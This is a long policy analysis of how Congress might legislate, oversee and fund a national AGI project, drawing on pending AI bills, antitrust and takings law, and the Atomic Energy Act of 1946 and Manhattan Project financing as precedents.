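S. 2938 is less drastic than its mention of nationalization suggests. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up its testing program. The program would, among other tasks, develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for overseeing advanced AI, and update it every year. Blackburn's draft repeats these provisions almost word for word.

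Under S. 2938, the secretary could only recommend a takeover. The bill gives the department no power to buy a company, vote its shares or replace its managers, and no money to do so, so Congress would have to pass a second law. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the recommendation could arrive as late as December 27, and Congress would start work on a takeover only after that. In a scenario that allows one to two years, the study could take half the time or more.

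The bill also sets a lower bar for superintelligence than the name suggests. Its definition includes AI that matches human performance across most tasks, if it can work independently for long stretches and might modify itself in ways that escape human control. Many people would call that AGI, so the department would be studying nationalization for roughly the kind of system that a national AGI project would try to build.

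### The antitrust exemption

If the government bought the labs and ran them itself, it might not need an antitrust exemption, because the Supreme Court has held that federal antitrust law does not apply to the government. Labs that stayed in private hands would need one. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and its Section 8 bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. Under the Sherman Act, customers who prove that competitors conspired can collect three times their losses.

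In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about and supported their scheme to prop up gasoline prices. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity from antitrust law, because Congress had not authorized the scheme. If the president asked a frontier lab to pool its research with other labs, its lawyers would presumably warn executives that the request would not give them immunity either.

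Congress could exempt everything the labs do from federal antitrust law, or only their work for the project. A full exemption would be simpler, but the labs could then agree on prices for their existing chatbots. A narrow exemption would let them share chips, weights and research while still competing for customers. The law would also have to override state antitrust laws explicitly, because a state attorney general could otherwise sue over conduct that Congress meant to permit.

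### Limits on training outside the project

Merging today's labs would not stop anyone from starting a new one, including researchers who disliked the project and resigned. To prevent this, Congress could ban private training above a threshold, require a license for it, or control the chips. In 1946, Congress went as far as giving the government a monopoly on nuclear material.

The pause and ban in the Sanders and Casar bill are the most severe current example. A company that broke the rules would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty", and they compare the bill's prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their summary, the bill would ban any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence, defined to include AI that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that would make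 a national AGI project illegal. If both laws passed, the law creating the project would have to exempt it from the ban.

Licensing would leave more room for ordinary research. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, and that only companies that accept oversight should be able to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. To catch secret training, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared job would fail to answer in time. The auditors would learn that it was in use, but not what it was computing.

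Controlling construction is a much blunter method. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Labs could still train models in the data centers they already have. Unless Congress made an exception, a moratorium would also prevent the project from building its own.

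All these measures target training or the hardware for it, but a lab can also make progress by running a model it already has. In many takeoff scenarios, thousands of copies of a finished model work as researchers inside the company. The release ban in S. 2938 would not apply to these copies, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. A project law that limited only training could leave a private lab free to automate its research with a model it had already trained.

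### Secrecy and clearances

Under the classification rules that presidents set by executive order, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. Those rules would cover work inside the project but not a discovery at an outside university or company. Congress could extend secrecy to private AI research by statute, but that would create legal risks for researchers across a large academic field and invite First Amendment challenges.

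It seems the law would have to include some protection for the weights. Belfield cites the RAND Corporation's five-level security scale. In 2024 no company had reached even the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top levels are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments.

Clearances could be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. Normally only American citizens can hold one, and many researchers at frontier labs are foreign. Background checks can also take months. If Congress applied the ordinary rules on the first day, the project might lose a good part of its staff just as it was supposed to bring them together. The law could instead grant temporary access to people who already work with the models, and require full clearances only for those who handle the weights or military uses.

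### Compensation and the courts

The law needs a compensation clause because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Without one, the companies could still sue for payment, but the litigation might last for years, and Congress would not know how much it had committed to spend. The clause should set the date of valuation, since a lab would be worth far less the day after Congress banned private training than the day before. It should also name who sets the value and whether the owners get cash, bonds or shares in the project. S. 4825 avoids these questions by calling the transfer a tax, which is one reason to expect the constitutional challenge that the Congressional Research Service has warned about. The amounts are very large, since half of OpenAI was worth $250 billion at its October 2025 valuation.

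Calling the transfer a tax could also delay legal challenges, because the Anti-Injunction Act generally stops people from suing to block a federal tax before they pay it. Under S. 4825, a lab might therefore have to hand over half its shares and then sue to get them back while the government's directors already sat on its board.

A law that took labs over openly would not have that advantage. If it did not mention the courts, companies could file suits around the country and ask each judge to freeze the project while the case went on. In the steel case, a district judge ruled against Truman three weeks after the seizure. Congress could try to bar lawsuits, but judges read such clauses narrowly when constitutional rights are at stake, and companies could challenge the bar itself in court.

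The TikTok law offers a better model. It sent every challenge to one appeals court in Washington and set a deadline for filing. President Biden signed it in April 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it less than nine months later. A project law could use the same procedure and let the work continue during the litigation, as long as the companies could recover damages if they won. Even so, nine months is a large part of the time available in a takeoff scenario.

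### Which safeguards belong in the statute

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven sets of safety measures for a centralized project, including emergency pauses, audits and limits on AI systems that do research. The project's managers could adopt most of them as internal rules. Congress has to act where a safeguard must bind the managers themselves or requires changing an existing law.

The clearest case is a board that can refuse permission for a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. They would do this at several points, such as before training starts and before the project uses a finished model for its own research, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree each time. She wants an act of Congress to establish these powers. The nearest existing body in the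 nuclear weapons program can demand answers from the Energy Department but can't make it follow recommendations. A president who set up an AI board by executive order could overrule or abolish it the first time it refused. Belfield describes a technical version of this veto, in which chips would not begin a large training run until every party had approved it cryptographically, but the hardware would take time to develop.

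Whistleblower protection also needs legislation. Contractors' employees already have some protection if they report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger would be hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That could invite disclosures from employees who are sincere but wrong, so the law should probably direct disclosures first to cleared investigators and congressional committees.

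Congress could put her pause rules in the statute or leave them to the project. Under these rules, any technical employee could stop a training run immediately through a designated officer. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. She accepts that this creates some risk of sabotage. Congress should write the right to call a pause into law, because a contractor could otherwise fire whoever used it. It should leave the danger thresholds to the project, because the science of testing models is immature and a number in a statute would become outdated, as a compute threshold would.

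These safeguards would conflict with the race to AGI that the US-China commission recommended. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. If Congress required both the race and the safety cases in one law, the director would be legally obliged both to hurry and to pause, so Congress would need to specify which duty prevails.

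### When it ends

S. 2938 would end its testing program after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 4825 has no end date, which suits a fund that is supposed to pay dividends indefinitely. For a consolidated project, an open-ended law would give the government permanent control of the technology, including under presidents whom the Congress that passed it would not have trusted with that control. A short deadline would risk a lapse like the Defense Production Act's, perhaps in the middle of a training run.

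Seven years would also be several times longer than most takeoff scenarios. Congress could instead end the project when it achieved AGI, but someone would have to certify that it had, and that could be disputed for a long time because the commission has two conflicting definitions of AGI. A fixed term of two or three years, with a guaranteed vote on renewal well before it expired, would be easier to administer.

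The law would also have to say what happens to the project's assets when it ends. Congress could return buildings and chips to their former owners, but a model that several labs had built together would not belong to any one of them. The government could keep the model, license it to all the former owners, or put it into a new company and divide the shares. If the law left this open, the project's authority would expire while the weights were still on its servers, and no official would clearly have the power to run the model, sell it, or pay the people guarding it.

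## The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent

Congress has written most of these clauses before, for nuclear technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the federal government the only legal owner of the material used in atomic bombs and of nearly all the plants that produced it. It put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of both. President Truman signed the act 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the commission took over five months later. A national AGI project that moved at that pace would be running in about a year and a half, which is within the time many takeoff scenarios allow. But Congress had a much easier job in 1946, because the government already owned the atomic bomb project.

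### The War Department's bill

The executive branch had a draft before the public knew the bomb existed. In July 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, worked on legislation for a peacetime agency much like the Manhattan Project. It would have had a nine-member commission with a strong military presence, according to a history by the Department of Energy (2010). On October 3, two months after Hiroshima, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the resulting bill, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

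May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, scheduled a single day of hearings. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and other officials supported the bill there. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected. Under the bill, the commissioners would serve part-time, while the full-time administrator and deputy could be military officers. Anyone who broke the security rules could face ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, but Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and others went to Washington to fight it.

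The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the scientists founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and won support from the League of Women Voters, labor unions and farmers. Time's *The Atomic Age* reported that some of the scientists talked of violating the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. May gave them a second day of hearings on October 18.

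The bill stalled in the Senate over which committee should handle it. Some senators feared that sending it to Military Affairs would signal that atomic energy was only for war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a report on how Congress oversaw the atomic program. On October 22 the Senate got around the dispute by creating an 11-member special committee. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut who had proposed the committee, chaired it.

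The White House was also having second thoughts, because the May-Johnson bill severely limited the president's power to remove the people running the program. Truman privately withdrew his support soon after May's committee approved the bill in November. The museum gives more of the credit for the reversal to the scientists and the public outcry. Both explanations are plausible, and the outcry would have made it easier for a president who already disliked the bill to drop it.

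### The McMahon bill

McMahon's committee began its hearings on November 27 and spent weeks learning nuclear physics. On December 20 he introduced S. 1717, which gave control to five full-time civilian commissioners. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, Truman (1946) backed an all-civilian commission and exclusive government ownership of bomb material. He judged that "the disadvantages of Government monopoly are small" compared with the danger of letting anyone else own it. He also asked for the law "with utmost speed", but enacting it took another six months.

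Two weeks after the letter, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained information about the Manhattan Project. The senators responded by toughening the bill. They renamed its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and added a committee to represent the military. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous voice vote on June 1, 1946.

The House was more divided. Its Military Affairs Committee held hearings from June 11 to June 26 (*Atomic energy*, 1946). In the floor debate on July 20, some members worried that the commission would shut private companies out of the technology, and others worried that it would fail to keep the bomb secret. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many disliked the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for national security without it. Supporters of the May-Johnson approach tried and failed to send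 the bill back to committee. The House then passed it by more than three to one, with an amendment reserving a seat on the commission for the military. *Time* reported that the senators held firm in the conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' versions, and that the House backed down.

| Step | Date | Months since previous step | Months since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: Hiroshima | August 6, 1945 | – | 0 |
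| May-Johnson bill | October 3, 1945 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Introduction: McMahon bill | December 20, 1945 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Senate passage | June 1, 1946 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| House passage | July 20, 1946 | 1.6 | 11.4 |
| Enactment | August 1, 1946 | 0.4 | 11.8 |
| Operation: commission takes over | January 1, 1947 | 5.0 | 16.9 |

The McMahon bill itself took 7.4 months from introduction to signature. Funding has no separate date in the table because the Army was already paying for the program with money Congress had approved in secret during the war. The act only authorized "such sums as may be necessary". The commissioners started work before the Senate had confirmed them, and the confirmation hearings lasted into March 1947.

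May's attempt to hurry probably delayed the law. Officials had drafted the bill in private, and it then received one day of friendly testimony. This process alienated the experts whose cooperation the program needed. Sponsors of an AI bill would also be tempted to rush, and frontier lab researchers would be at least as well placed as those experts to resist the bill.

### What the act contained

Congress let the president choose the five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation, and remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission could hire and pay staff outside civil service rules when it thought this necessary. An AI project would need this exemption even more.

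The monopoly covered "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The commission took ownership of all such material in the country and had to compensate any previous owner. Nobody else could own a plant capable of making enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, although contractors could run the government's plants. Universities and companies could borrow small amounts of the material for research. Uranium ore could remain privately owned, but once it was mined, nobody could transfer more than trivial quantities without a license.

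The commission could add new materials to the definition by itself, whereas S. 2938, the AI testing bill, would leave such changes to Congress.

The act's secrecy rules covered more than government documents. The act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" because the restriction applied from the moment someone thought of it, even in a private laboratory. Scientists had protested against ten-year sentences, but the act allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

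An AI law could copy this definition, but the definition might not survive a First Amendment challenge. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled from public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was constitutional. AI researchers have also published far more about their field than physicists had about the bomb by 1946.

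Three other provisions would be useful to anyone drafting an AI law:

- **Clearances:** People who had held access under the Manhattan Project could keep it while the FBI investigated them. Without this, the new agency might have opened with hardly anyone allowed to do the work.
- **Patents:** The act banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and it canceled existing ones with compensation. Inventors had 60 days to report such discoveries. Frontier labs mostly protect their methods by keeping them secret, so for AI the duty to report would matter more than the ban.
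- **Compensation:** The commission set the price of any property it took. An owner who thought the price too low received half at once and could sue for the rest, while the government could take immediate possession of property it condemned. If officials valued a lab at $500 billion, they would have to pay a dissatisfied owner $250 billion before any court had ruled.

The Military Liaison Committee was the compromise over civilian control. The commission had to consult the committee's Army and Navy representatives on everything related to weapons and keep them informed. If they objected to a decision, they could appeal to the secretary of war or the navy, who could take the matter to the president. The president also decided each year whether the commission could make bombs, and he could order it to hand them over to the armed forces. Civilians had custody of the weapons at first, but from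 the Eisenhower administration onward the military held nearly all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The act created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the powerful Atomic Energy Commission. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Joint committees usually only study a subject, but this one received every bill on atomic energy and could send its own bills to both chambers. The Congressional Research Service calls it the only permanent joint committee in modern times with such power over legislation.

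The Joint Committee wrote one bill and sent it to both chambers with identical reports, instead of the usual separate House and Senate bills. If the chambers still passed different versions, members of the Joint Committee negotiated the compromise in conference. Only four of the yearly bills authorizing the commission's work from 1958 to 1977 needed a conference.

The Joint Committee also had information that the rest of Congress lacked. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

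In 1951, Congress began requiring the commission to submit certain decisions to the Joint Committee and wait before acting, so that Congress had a chance to block them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot block executive actions without passing a law, so an AI committee could not have the same power.

The Joint Committee's members were committed to developing nuclear power, which made them effective but eventually discredited them. By the early 1970s critics were pointing out that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work between a regulator and a research agency. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other committees had already been taking over parts of its jurisdiction.

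*Public Law 95-110*, enacted in September 1977, abolished the Joint Committee and gave its work to ordinary committees of each chamber. It still required agencies to keep Congress fully informed.

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested a similar joint committee for intelligence, but Congress did not create one. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) quoted a senior Republican Senate aide saying that "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee" and that one for intelligence would weaken oversight. The aide had an interest in keeping the Senate's powers, but every committee that would lose jurisdiction over AI has a similar interest. A joint committee created by the authorizing law would also come too late to speed that law's passage, though it could help with later amendments.

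### Why an AI law would be harder

The 1946 law reorganized a public project. At its peak the Manhattan Project had employed about 130,000 people, and the government owned its main plants, its bombs and its bomb material. The act required the president to transfer them to the commission. Companies such as DuPont had worked as contractors, so no large private firm lost its main business. Both the May-Johnson and McMahon bills provided for government control of bomb material, and the long fight was mostly over which officials would exercise it. Supporters of an AI bill would have to settle that question too, but they would first have to persuade Congress to take over some of the most valuable companies in the country.

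Delay also did little harm in 1946 because the bomb already worked and the Army kept the program going. It tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, while Congress was still working on the bill. Congress would have to pass an AI law while labs were still competing and improving their models. By the time the law took effect, the models it was written for might be obsolete.

An emergency could make Congress move faster than it did in 1946. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the scientists in charge of wartime research, had predicted that other countries could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years. Lawmakers who believed them still had time for a long debate. If Congress thought a rival government was months from AGI, it might accept a less carefully drafted bill. But lawmakers in 1946 knew what the bomb had done to two cities, while lawmakers acting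 before AGI exists would have to rely on disputed tests and forecasts.

The Senate's special committee is probably the most useful procedural lesson. It gave the Senate a small group that could concentrate on one bill, and the McMahon bill was introduced 59 days after the committee was created. Either chamber could create a similar committee for AI without the other chamber's approval or the president's signature.

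### How long the monopoly lasted

Congress acknowledged in the act's first section that any such law would "necessarily be subject to revision". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the commission took over. Britain, which had helped build the American bomb, could no longer get restricted data and developed its own bomb. Congress had passed the act without seeing a secret wartime agreement with the British, and McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if Congress had seen it.

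Congress loosened the government's domestic monopoly in 1954, when the Eisenhower administration wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. The Joint Committee's chairman, Representative Sterling Cole, introduced the final bill on June 30, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* became law on August 30. It allowed companies to own and operate reactors under license. The government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, and the government still has a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

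The government's monopoly on reactors lasted eight years, its monopoly on fuel lasted 18, and its monopoly on weapons continues after 80. Congress ended the commercial monopolies first, even though nuclear power had hardly any commercial market in 1946. AI companies already have customers, so a monopoly on all advanced AI would face commercial pressure from the start. Congress could more easily sustain a monopoly limited to military systems or the most dangerous models, if it could keep the boundary between those and commercial AI fixed.

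## How Congress would pay for the project

The Atomic Energy Commission inherited plants that the Army had built and was still paying to run. A national AGI project would need money for chips and electricity from its first day, and it would compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world.

### The scale of AI spending

The Congressional Research Service reports that large American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and that AI investment in the United States is projected to be nearly $600 billion in 2026. Chan's figure of $650 billion for four companies is higher, probably because it includes what they build abroad.

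For comparison, the CHIPS and Science Act provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors over five years. The current defense appropriations law totals $838.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. Discretionary funding, the money Congress provides through appropriations bills rather than through standing laws such as Social Security, totaled $1,759 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

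The table also includes two smaller budgets from Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Berg and Ho took the share of the economy that the Manhattan Project and NASA each received at their peak, and applied it to the 2025 economy.

| Cost per year | Against the CHIPS Act's $52.7 billion | Share of 2026 defense act | Share of 2026 discretionary funding |
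|---|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (Manhattan Project's peak share) | 2.3 times | 15% | 7% |
| $244 billion (NASA's peak share) | 4.6 times | 29% | 14% |
| $420 billion (companies' AI infrastructure, 2025) | 8 times | 50% | 24% |
| $600 billion (US AI investment, 2026) | 11 times | 72% | 34% |

To match private investment, Congress would have to provide $600 billion a year, 11 times what the CHIPS Act provided over five years. Borrowing all of it would add roughly 30 percent to a deficit that reached $2.0 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal year 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

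The project would probably need much less than that. Epoch AI found in a later analysis that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, although the top labs' share may grow a lot within a few years. A project that combined the labs and left other cloud customers alone might cost somewhere between the second and third rows of the table. These are running costs, including new chips and data centers. Buying the companies would be a separate expense that could easily exceed a year of running costs, since OpenAI alone was worth $500 billion in October 2025.

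The labs could cover some of the project's running costs by continuing to sell access to their models while working for the government. But federal agencies must normally hand money they receive to the Treasury, so the authorizing law would have to let a government-owned project keep its revenue. If the project stopped commercial sales for security reasons, Congress would have to replace that revenue as well as the private investment.

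### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho assume spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. At the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, a dollar buys about 22 billion operations per second, and they assume this amount grows by 30 percent a year. If all the chips trained one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, using a faster, less precise number format, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second calculation, based on the growth of Nvidia's sales, gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

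Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and 2,000 times the threshold in S. 2938, the AI testing bill. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, so Berg and Ho don't expect power to hold the project back before chips do. They also suggest requisitioning electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer allows requisitioning. The government could still use priority orders to get gas turbines ahead of other buyers.

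The estimate dates from July 2025 and is now partly out of date. An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion would now be less than half of what companies are investing in the United States in a single year. The dates have also slipped, because a project first funded in 2027 would be in its third year of purchases in 2029.

The estimate of the effect of consolidation alone has probably aged better. Combining the country's AI computing power would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, even without new construction, and bring forward progress in scale by about a year. Congress might therefore gain more from the legal power to combine existing chips than from an appropriation for new ones, though it would have to compensate the owners.

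Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support. They acknowledge that such a large buyer could drive up chip prices and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Engineers also need time for smaller test runs before they commit to a giant one. A larger appropriation would do little about a supply cutoff or the time needed for test runs.

### Annual, multiyear and advance appropriations

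Unless the law provides otherwise, an agency must commit its annual appropriation by September 30, when the fiscal year ends. A director negotiating a ten-year electricity contract would not know whether Congress would fund the project the next year.

Congress also tends to provide money late. By November 30, 2026, two months into the fiscal year, it had not finished the 12 annual spending bills, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11, according to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Parts of the government had already shut down twice that year. The second shutdown, at the Department of Homeland Security, lasted from February 14 to April 30.

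Congress can give an agency more time to spend its money by adding a few words to a spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft of the next defense bill, would let the Army National Guard use $6.3 million until September 30, 2028. Congress can also provide "no-year" money, which stays available until the agency has spent it. With enough of it in reserve, the project could keep a training run going through a government shutdown. But the extra time doesn't increase the amount, and a later Congress can cancel whatever is left.

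The US-China commission recommended multiyear contracts, but these don't come with multiyear money, and Congress still has to fund them separately. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports such contracts for munitions. It warns against using them for programs that "lack design maturity or proven production ability", and nobody has a mature design for AGI. The committee also points out that, without enough money in the regular budget, these contracts tie up a growing share of it and leave less for unforeseen needs.

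Advance appropriations let Congress approve money now for future years. The infrastructure law of 2021 did this for 2022 through 2026, including $64 billion for 2026. Companies could plan around such a schedule, but it would work poorly in a takeoff scenario. If progress doubled the project's need for chips in 2028, the director could not spend the 2029 money early without another law. The schedule is also not guaranteed, since the president has proposed canceling $20 billion of the infrastructure law's funding.

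### Direct spending and emergency money

The authorizing law could provide the money itself, which is called direct or mandatory spending. This would avoid a delay like that of the CHIPS semiconductor program, which Congress authorized in January 2021 but did not fund for 19 months.

The Trump administration tried this method for military AI. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, asked for $350 billion in direct spending, including $102.5 billion for "next-generation technology and autonomy". One new program, for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, would get $4.2 billion and depends entirely on this direct spending, according to the military news site Defence Blog. Across its whole budget, the Pentagon wants $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*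 (Edwards, 2026). That is about a quarter of the smallest budget in the table.

The administration wanted to pass the $350 billion through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but restricts what a bill can contain. By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026). Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into their annual defense bill. Most of this was for munitions, missile defense and F-35 fighters, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

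In its explanatory statement, the committee criticizes the use of direct spending for long-term programs. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, agencies had committed only half of its defense money, and temporary funding laws don't renew such money when it runs out. The committee writes the annual appropriations bills, so it has an interest in preferring them. But having half its money uncommitted after the first year would be a serious problem for a project with one to two years to produce results.

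Congress can also label spending as an emergency, which exempts it from limits that would otherwise force cuts elsewhere. In 2025 Congress provided $127 billion in new emergency funding, slightly more than a Manhattan-sized project would cost in a year. In 2026 it provided almost none. Congress could therefore fund at least one year of the project this way if enough members agreed that there was an emergency. It would have to apply the label again to fund later years the same way, and the label doesn't raise revenue to cover the cost.

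### Loans and shares

Loans look cheap in the federal budget because Congress has to appropriate only the expected loss, not the full amount lent. The Pentagon's request includes $20 billion to support lending by its Office of Strategic Capital, which has authority to lend $200 billion. If the $20 billion covered all of those loans, each dollar Congress appropriated would support ten dollars of lending. At that ratio, $244 billion in loans would require an appropriation of about $24 billion.

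That ratio applies only to borrowers who are likely to repay. A company could borrow to build a data center and repay the loan from customer revenue, but a secret laboratory without customers could not. AI chips are also poor collateral because they lose value quickly. If officials expected to lose half of what they lent, lending the same $244 billion would cost Congress $122 billion.

Congress could instead let the project borrow directly. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation, can have up to $30 billion in bonds outstanding and repays them by selling electricity. An AGI project that borrowed this way would also need something to sell, so borrowing would suit a project that kept the labs' commercial business.

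Taking company shares could reduce the project's eventual cost. The government might receive them in exchange for funding, as it did with Intel, or collect them as a tax, as S. 4825 would. The Department of War also wants $1 billion for a national security investment fund, which would invest in technologies including AI hardware and then fund itself from its returns. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, $1 billion would buy 0.2 percent of the company.

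But the project could not pay operating costs such as electricity with shares. It would have to sell them, giving up some of the government's control, or wait for dividends from companies that are spending heavily to grow. If the government announced plans to take over the labs, private buyers might pay far less for the shares than they were worth before.

The most practical combination is probably a large no-year appropriation in the authorizing law, enough for the first year or two, with loans for data centers that will have commercial customers. Annual appropriations could take over later. Congress would give up some control at the start, when it knew least about how the project would go.

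### Why temporary funding laws bar new programs

When Congress misses the deadline for its annual spending bills, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at roughly last year's funding level. Some of these last all year. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* lists four since 2000 that did so for at least some agencies, and the one for 2025 covered all 12 annual bills.

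The current continuing resolution passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it four weeks before the fiscal year began. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) forbids agencies to use the money it provides to start any project that had no funding in 2026. It also bars the Pentagon from raising production rates and requires all agencies to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to keep existing work going.

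These provisions are standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* explains that such limits preserve Congress's freedom to make full-year decisions later. An agency allowed to start a program in October might have signed contracts and hired staff by the time Congress decided in March whether it wanted the program.

Suppose Congress authorized an AGI project in January 2027 but left its funding to the annual spending bills. The government would probably be running on another temporary spending law by then, since the administration has suggested one that lasts until March 31. That law would give the project no money for chips.

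Congress can get around the temporary law's ban on new programs by writing an exception, known as an anomaly. The 2027 text has several, including one that lets the Pentagon spend up to $2.853 billion on "National Security Systems." A Manhattan-sized project would need about 43 times as much. The ban also applies only to money from the temporary law, so it would not affect an appropriation in the project's own authorizing law. Congress can therefore fund any new program it wants, but the program's supporters have to remember to ask, and every exception gives opponents another chance to bargain.

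### How Congress paid for the Manhattan Project in secret

The government's first spending on the research that led to the atomic bomb was $6,000 in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. As the program grew, the Roosevelt administration took money that Congress had approved for other military work. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) names the Army Corps of Engineers' appropriations and a budget line called "Expediting Production" as sources. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, supervised the "Expediting Production" funds.

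By 1944, officials feared that Germany was ahead and that diverted money would no longer be enough. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how they then approached Congress. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush met House leaders, including Speaker Sam Rayburn, who had never heard of Bush. Stimson and other officials met separately with a few senators. They telephoned one senator an hour beforehand to invite him and told him not to let even his staff know where he was going.

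Roosevelt administration officials asked congressional leaders to provide $800 million for the Manhattan Project and to discourage questions about it. The leaders put the money under "expediting production" in that year's military spending bill. Seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for. Edmondson read the floor debates and found that nobody had questioned the item. The National Constitution Center, drawing on General Groves's later account, reports that the leaders told other members such items were part of the war effort and should not be questioned.

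The size of the war budget also helped. The federal government spent more than $90 billion in fiscal year 1944, so $800 million was less than 1 percent of the total.

The secret was becoming harder to keep by February 1945, when Patterson wrote his memo. The project employed 120,000 people, and members of Congress had heard about it from their constituents, who passed on rumors of waste and expensive housing. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the plutonium works in Washington State. When the department needed more money that month, it told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had already spent $1.2 billion. It declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee didn't object.

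Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military spending, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more about the Manhattan Project. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. Patterson then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he hoped would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel eventually got to visit Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee.

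### Whether today's classified budget could hide it

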